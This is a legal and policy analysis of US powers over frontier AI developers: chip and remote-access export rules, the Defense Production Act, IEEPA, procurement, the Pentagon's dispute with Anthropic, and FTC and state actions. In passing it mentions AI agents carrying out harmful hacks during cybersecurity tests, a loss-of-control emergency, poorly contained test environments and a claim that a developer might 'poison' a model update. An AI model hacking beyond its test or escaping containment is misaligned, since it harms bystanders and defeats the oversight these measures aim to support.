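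## Can control of chips and cloud computing stand in for control of models?

Controls on chips and cloud computing can only partly replace control of models. They can act before a frontier model exists, by keeping a foreign company from getting the computing power to train it. But the American controls deal with chips abroad and foreign customers, and put almost no limits on what an American developer does in a data centre at home.

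### Why hardware is easier to regulate

Advanced chips are easier to track than model weights. Weights are a file, which a thief can copy without taking the original, while a chip is an object that somebody has to make, ship and plug in, and it can be in only one place at a time. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so an official who wants to count them can start with those companies' sales records. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

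Large clusters of chips also need buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the Malaysian capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

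Hardware is an imprecise target for regulation because chips have many uses. The same cluster can train a frontier model, recommend videos or forecast the weather, and regulators can't tell which by counting the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration, extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions by country. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, while China and Russia remained cut off. For the countries in between, *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* (Crouse, 2025) lists an exemption for orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips and a general cap of 50,000 per country. Buyers that met security requirements could get up to 320,000 over two years.

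The rule also controlled some models directly. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to the list of controlled technology. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in Executive Order 14110. BIS would also enforce security conditions on storing the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

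The rule exempted open-weight models. A developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in India, but it could have published the same weights to everyone without one. The rule was reasonable protection against theft and quiet transfers, but its requirements did not depend on whether a model was dangerous, and it never required a safety test.

Chipmakers objected. An Nvidia vice president wrote, in a statement quoted by FedScoop, that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs" and would do nothing for security. The Trump administration objected mainly on diplomatic grounds. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading" them to a second tier, according to CNA's *US warns against use of Huawei Ascend AI chips 'anywhere'*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies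 had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule for another 18 months, which caused some confusion. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The rule had moved part of that requirement to a different section of the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Exporters could therefore wonder whether BIS had stopped enforcing the older requirement along with the rule. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that it had not, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

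The formal rescission on 19 November 2026 removed the control on weights along with the country tiers. BIS had restricted Anthropic's models five months earlier. An official who wants to stop an export of weights now has no specific control-list entry to cite, and would probably need another is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The rule of November 2026

The document that repealed the Diffusion Rule also closed a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but apparently let them rent time on those chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company led until recently by a Chinese executive, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration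 moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. Its new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 units of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Suppose a Malaysian data centre orders Nvidia chips:

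1. The supplier must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them.
2. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt.
3. If the checks reveal no such use, the supplier can ship without a licence under this section, but it must warn the data centre that a later change of use would need permission. Malaysia is also one of five countries for which most shipments now need a licence anyway.
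4. If the data centre later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the data centre itself needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

The checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. A Singaporean company that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese one can trigger the requirement, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

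The other four countries are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from that country-based requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports must state the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review (2026).

### How much computing power is 12 million units?

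The unit is total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, which fit in 95 standard eight-chip servers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s, both newer Nvidia chips, would be enough.

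The next table compares the threshold with larger groups of chips. The last column assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed at the precision commonly used for training. For an H100, that peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips.

| Group of chips | Number | Total TPP | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
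|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 758 | 12 million | 10 years |
| Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders | 1,700 | 27 million | 4.7 years |
| DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 | 2,048 | 32 million | 3.9 years |
| xAI's Colossus cluster when it opened in 2024 | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 29 days |

The threshold is less than 1% of the Colossus cluster as it was in 2024, and ten years is too long to spend training a model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low". But a threshold set at the size of a frontier cluster would miss smaller clusters that can still train or run advanced models. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. On 758 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours (2,800,000 ÷ 758), or five months, which is slow but feasible. A cluster of this size could also fine-tune a model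 for hacking or run many copies of a finished one, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them.

A low threshold gives up some of the advantages of regulating hardware. Ninety-five servers use about a megawatt and fit in one large room, so an inspector would not notice them from outside. BIS therefore has to depend on suppliers and data centres to report honestly.

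To account for companies that split their computing between sites, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites would apparently stay under the threshold. It could use them to run finished models, but connecting the sites for one training run would probably make them count as linked.

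### Is the rule on firmer ground than the order to Anthropic?

BIS has a better legal argument here than it had against Anthropic in June, because a chip is clearly an item under the export regulations. The regulations apply to a chip when it leaves the United States, and BIS has long been able to set conditions on how a buyer may use it. They also treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer arguably makes such a change, even though no chip moves.

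The argument is weaker for services that were already running. If a data centre has rented chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, nothing has changed, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. BIS's earlier advice that cloud computing is not an export also counts against the argument, as does its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not enacted.

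BIS also claims that its 2023 rule always required a licence for chips abroad if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a strong complaint about fairness, even if a court accepted the new reading.

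### Cloud companies as a source of information

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent American chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. This is plausible, since Patel said in 2025 that ByteDance was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

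In January 2024, Commerce had proposed a way to monitor such customers. Its draft regulation relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer's training run for a large model that could be used for cyberattacks, including the run's expected size and dates and the customer's security practices.

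Commerce does not appear to have finished the regulation, so cloud providers have no duty to make these reports. The proposal's identity checks came from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, and a new draft could still build on that order. The reports on training runs came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked. IEEPA would probably still allow them, but a President would have to give a new instruction.

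Even if finalized, the regulation would have covered only foreign customers, so if OpenAI trained a model on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft would not have had to report it.

### What this does for safety at home

Chip controls can reduce catastrophic risk by limiting the number of organisations able to build the most capable models. A government worried about a Chinese developer's safety practices can't inspect the developer, but it can make chips harder to get. If the controls widen the American lead, they might also give American developers more room to slow down. But the controls don't require them to slow down, and a developer could just as easily use the lead to build a more powerful model.

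The controls also depend heavily on diplomacy, and a safety rule that officials relax when trade talks go well would not be very reliable. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November the agency described its own remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. Global News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

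These controls do not make a domestic developer safer. An American company with poor containment can buy as many chips as it can afford and install them in the United States without a licence.

The records could be more useful than the restrictions. Chip suppliers now have to record who owns the data centres' customers abroad, and some must report sales every month. Export law does not extend these duties to domestic sales, but BIS could request similar information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act while it remains in force. A survey of a few chip suppliers and cloud companies would probably reveal most of the large clusters in the country. Other governments may collect such records first. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their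 chip imports and power use.

Officials could use the records to check what developers tell them. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and declares a single training run of 10²⁶ operations for the year. At 40% of peak speed, its chips could perform:

0.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

The declared run would account for only about 8% of that. The company might have a good explanation, because serving customers and running small experiments also take a lot of computing power. But officials would know to ask about the rest, which they wouldn't if they had only the company's own account of its training.

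Hardware records can't show whether a model can design a pathogen, whether its safeguards work, or how the company uses it internally. A chip's sales record looks the same whether the chip is training a new model or running an agent in a badly sealed test environment. To tell these uses apart, officials would need the cloud provider's usage logs or direct access to the developer. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no outside provider for officials to ask.

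## Can emergency and purchasing powers compel a developer?

The US government can make a developer fill defence orders first, and it can stop buying from a developer that rejects its terms. It is less clear whether the government can force a developer to change a model or its conditions of use. The Pentagon raised the question in February 2026, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

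### Priority and allocation orders

Title I of the DPA lets the President interfere directly with what companies sell and to whom. He has to consider an order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, but he doesn't have to declare an emergency. Executive Order 13603 delegates this power to six agencies, and BIS administers the main regulations. Like section 705, this power lapses if Congress does not extend the Act.

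Officials give each priority order one of two ratings. A "DO" order comes before a company's ordinary business, and a "DX" order comes before both DO orders and ordinary business. A defence agency could use a priority order to get access to an AI model ahead of its other customers. LawAI mentions a suggestion that the government could secure cloud computing this way in a crisis.

An allocation order goes further, because the President can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. This is the closest that existing law comes to a control on chips inside the United States. In theory, it could work like this:

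1. The President finds that advanced chips are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the country can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious hardship in the civilian market. The Act requires this finding before he controls the general distribution of a material to civilians.
2. BIS publishes safety conditions, such as an outside test of a developer's containment before any large training run.
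3. BIS orders chip suppliers to sell only to developers that meet the conditions.
4. A developer that fails gets no new chips until it complies. Alternatively, BIS could order it to put other work ahead of its frontier models.

The finding in the first step would probably be the hardest part to defend. Chips may well be scarce, but scarcity would not be the reason for the safety conditions. If supply caught up with demand, the conditions would lose their legal basis even though the danger remained. The developer would also keep the chips it already had, unless officials tried to allocate the use of its data centres as "facilities".

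The use of priority orders during the COVID-19 pandemic is a weak precedent for such a scheme, because federal agencies used them to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. A developer could argue in court that presidents use Title I to relieve shortages, and that this order would deliberately create one.

Sources disagree about whether the government used the allocation power during the pandemic. LawAI reports no use of that power since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies. In April 2020, FEMA relied on the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The purpose of that restriction was to leave more supplies for Americans, so it gives little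 support to an order that keeps a product from Americans because it is dangerous.

The regulations support the government's position more than the history does. They describe a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item. According to government guidance, officials can also use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks and catastrophic disasters.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

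The President can declare an emergency under IEEPA only if it comes wholly or largely from abroad and concerns national security, foreign policy or the economy. He can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Presidents use these powers often, mainly to impose sanctions. By LawAI's count in 2024, IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

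A President could use IEEPA to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and to set security rules for foreign developers that want American customers. Using IEEPA would avoid one weakness of the June order against Anthropic, because a subscription sold to a customer in London is a transaction with a foreign national whether or not a running model counts as an "item" under the export rules.

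But IEEPA does not cover personal communications, information or "informational materials". LawAI considers it unclear whether model weights sent overseas would fall under these exceptions, and a chatbot's answers look even more like information than weights do. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok largely because of the same exceptions. The Supreme Court has since rejected his use of IEEPA for tariffs. The Act also can't be used against an American developer that trains a model at home and sells it only to Americans.

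### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might let a President shut down a data centre. The President would have to proclaim a war or national emergency and consider the step necessary for national security or defence. The President could then close or take over radio stations, along with certain devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Congress added the devices in 1951 because it feared enemy bombers could follow signals to their targets.

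Computers fit the frequency range, because processors run at a few gigahertz and give off weak radiation. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", which does not describe a rack of servers well. LawAI still thinks the definition could arguably include most of the equipment in a data centre. It notes that no President has ever used section 606(c) and thinks its use on AI is unlikely.

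In a loss-of-control emergency, a President might issue such an order anyway, and the operator of a data centre would probably obey it and sue later. The order would be crude, because it would cut off every other customer in the building, which might include a hospital or a bank, while copies of the model in other countries would keep running.

### Conditions on contracts and grants

The government can decide what it buys, and on what terms, without an emergency. Under the Procurement Act, the President can set purchasing policy by executive order if the policy has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI calls this standard lenient and expects courts would uphold safety conditions in AI contracts. That may be a little optimistic, since several appeals courts blocked President Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees.

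A safety condition could be a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal contracts. The FAR already has clauses that require suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners to track ozone-depleting chemicals. A similar clause could forbid AI contractors from publishing an advanced model before an outside review.

The President has less freedom with grants, because Congress controls spending. Even so, the Biden administration planned to require recipients of federal research money to follow a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a pathogen.

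LawAI suggests that the government could reach developers that take no federal money by forbidding its contractors to do business with any developer that ignores the conditions. It calls this approach novel and aggressive but likely to hold up in court. The government already uses contract terms to pursue other policies. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) describes the Trump administration's renewed efforts to enforce its employment policies through federal contracts.

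### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

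In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

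At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply-chain risk", or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic's technology is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

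Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This resembled LawAI's idea of using contractors to pressure a developer, except that Hegseth was punishing the developer for keeping restrictions. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government did not carry out its threat to use the DPA.

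### Could the Defense Production Act have removed the limits?

The threat raised two questions about Title I that no court has answered. One is whether the government can demand a product that a company does not make. Title I lets the President "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Agencies including FEMA have read this to cover products the company doesn't ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whose work Rozenshtein discusses, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. The regulations partly support Baker. A company can normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

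The answer also matters for safety testing, because a developer could refuse to hand over an unreleased model by arguing that it does not yet supply it.

The other question is whether removing usage limits changes the product. The government could argue that Claude has the same weights and capabilities whatever the contract allows, so the government was only asking for different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. The regulations also normally let a company reject a buyer who won't accept its established terms of sale.

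Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The district court later found that the limits were purely contractual, which also helps the government on this narrow point, because removing them would not have changed the model.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act (DPA) defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, but a court might still hesitate. In 2016, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The FBI relied on an older and vaguer statute, the All Writs Act, so the government would start from a stronger position under the DPA. But it would again be asking a judge to make a company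 build something the company objects to.

| What the government orders | Is it a new product? | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, ahead of other customers | No | Strong |
| Existing model without contractual limits | Disputed | Uncertain, perhaps slightly favourable |
| Unreleased model, for testing | Arguably | Uncertain |
| Model retrained without its safeguards | Probably | Weak |

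### Two courts on the supply-chain designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect sensitive computer systems, but they define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
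| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from a contract dispute |

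In California, Judge Rita Lin found no basis for expecting Anthropic to commit sabotage. The Pentagon had first warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. When it became clear that Anthropic could not access models the military had deployed, government lawyers argued instead that it might "poison" a later version. Lin noted that many other defence suppliers could do the same with their updates.

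She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin's ruling still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with the company by ordinary means.

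The D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He added that the company's motive did not matter because the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

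Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malice mentioned just before it. Her reading fits the text better in one respect, because Congress had little reason to write "maliciously" if any change to a product's function counts as manipulation.

Under the majority's reading, an official who objected to a model's refusals could treat the training behind them as a supply-chain risk. This has wide consequences for AI safety because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that even a software company's ability to cut off a customer for non-payment might qualify as a supply-chain risk.

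The ruling could, however, make a future DPA order harder to defend. If Anthropic's restrictions are part of Claude's design, as the majority held, a version of Claude without them looks more like a new product.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is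 Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The court had not announced a decision by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### A power to add safeguards is also a power to remove them

The wording that might let a President allocate chips only to developers with good containment would also let him try to allocate them only to developers that drop their own restrictions. Purchasing can also be used either way. A contract clause can require a safety review, but Hegseth's memorandum used one to rule out usage limits. Title I and the Procurement Act leave the choice between these uses to the sitting President.

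The government had serious reasons for its position. Elected leaders, unlike AI company executives, answer for military decisions. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, which could be unworkable in combat. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The Pentagon also denied wanting the prohibited uses. According to WFMD, its spokesman said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

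If that is accurate, the two limits would have barely restricted the military in practice, though officials could still object to a supplier setting them. Critics also point out that a lawful use can be unsafe. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, and the developer may have the best evidence on it. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor a company decides them alone.

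The Pentagon had a strong case for choosing another supplier, which even Lin accepted it could do, but a much weaker case for threatening Anthropic's business with other companies. Four months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models following a report that their safeguards were too weak. Both decisions might be defensible, since one concerned military use and the other foreign access. But a developer now has to consider that the government could use different old powers to penalise it for restricting a model either too much or too little.

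## What can consumer, corporate and criminal law reach?

Consumer, corporate and criminal law apply to a developer's American customers, its board and its internal tests, which export controls mostly don't cover. In 2026 officials used these laws to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least nine states sued OpenAI. But under most of these laws, officials can bring a case only after a company has caused harm or broken a promise, and no court appears to have ordered a developer to change how it trains or tests a model.

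### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand and forbid

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. When it suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. Under section 6(b), it can also make companies answer questions for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about large investments in AI developers, and gave them 45 days to reply. That study was about competition, but the FTC could use the same power to ask every leading developer how it contains models during testing. Unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) has no expiry date and doesn't require a link to national defence.

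A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that none have tested. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, but not that the model hurt anyone or that the company meant to mislead. This is easier to show when the customer is a bank that chose the model for its safety record than when it is a student who uses it for free. It is harder still when the promise is about internal tests that customers never see.

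A developer can also avoid a deception case by withdrawing a promise before breaking it, or by making only vague promises. The White House Accord may help a little if the plans its signatories are due to announce are specific enough for the FTC to enforce.

The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no promise about it. The agency must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. For example, it would have to prove all three to challenge a developer's release of a model with weak safeguards against hacking.

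Injury is the hardest element to prove before an accident has happened. The FTC argued in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' files, that a practice can be "likely" to cause injury when the probability is low but the possible harm is large. A federal appeals court doubted this in 2016, though it later decided the case on another ground. If other courts share this doubt, a 1% chance of a disaster might not count as a likely injury, no matter how many people the disaster would kill.

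It is easier to show that the victims could not reasonably have avoided the harm. People hurt by an attack on a power grid have no dealings with the developer and can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot. The FTC has brought cases on behalf of such bystanders, for example against a website that sold people's private phone records.

The last element depends on which benefits the FTC weighs against the risk. A frontier model's total benefits could easily outweigh a modest risk. But if the developer could have added better safeguards in a month, the only benefit of releasing without them was access a month earlier.

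Criminal misuse of the model raises a further problem. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set the settlement order aside. He could hardly argue now that releasing a model is unfair just because an attacker might misuse it. A case over loss of control would fit his view better. In September 2026 he suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests carry out harmful hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

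The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law, so it doesn't always have to wait for an injury. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, only for breaking an order issued afterward. That order has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it demanded reasonable security without saying what the company should do. An order to "test models safely" would have the same defect, but an order to disconnect test systems from the internet probably would not.

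### The inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the AI industry. It sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October and plans to send subpoenas to other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, The News International reports. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

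This is probably the most detailed compulsory request the federal government has publicly made to frontier developers about incidents during testing. It could still end without a case, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* notes, although past FTC actions over computer security have produced billions of dollars in settlements. The agency does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company by early December. It keeps most of what it collects confidential during an investigation, so other agencies and the public may learn little for some time.

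### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California used charity law to obtain safety rules at OpenAI before any accident. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. In October 2024, Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and she worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

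OpenAI first wanted to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, stated that she did not object, subject to conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

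| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' decisions | On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Directors' real reasons are hard to prove |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits | The committee may choose not to act |
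| Separate boards | The committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director must stay off the for-profit company's board | The remaining directors can sit on both |
| Notice | The attorney general hears in advance of significant changes in governance | Notice is not a veto |

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and considers the rule on directors' decisions the most important. The coalition explains in an earlier assessment that the company's certificate of incorporation contains the mission. Directors who ignored the mission would therefore be violating the certificate, and Jennings could ask a Delaware court to intervene. Bonta could probably sue for breach of the memorandum. In either case, a court would have to decide whether directors had really put the mission first, which would be difficult because few boards would record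 that they had chosen profit over safety.

The attorneys general can investigate before they sue. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served a subpoena on OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The authority of OpenAI's safety committee covers model development as well as release, so Attorney General Jennings can reasonably ask what the committee knew about internal testing and what it did.

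Critics have questioned the nonprofit's independence. Its stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion at the time of the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The nonprofit therefore has a large financial interest in the growth of the company it is responsible for restraining.

The conditions are valuable because they apply before harm occurs, but other states could not easily copy them. Jennings and Bonta had leverage because OpenAI was a nonprofit that needed their consent. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies.

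### State consumer-protection suits

Every state also has its own consumer law, which usually resembles the FTC's and often lets the attorney general seek fines for a first violation. In August 2026, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve evidence and stop certain hacking tests until it could run them responsibly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) said the company might have broken consumer and privacy laws. The letter was not binding, but three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed it with a subpoena under the state's consumer statute.

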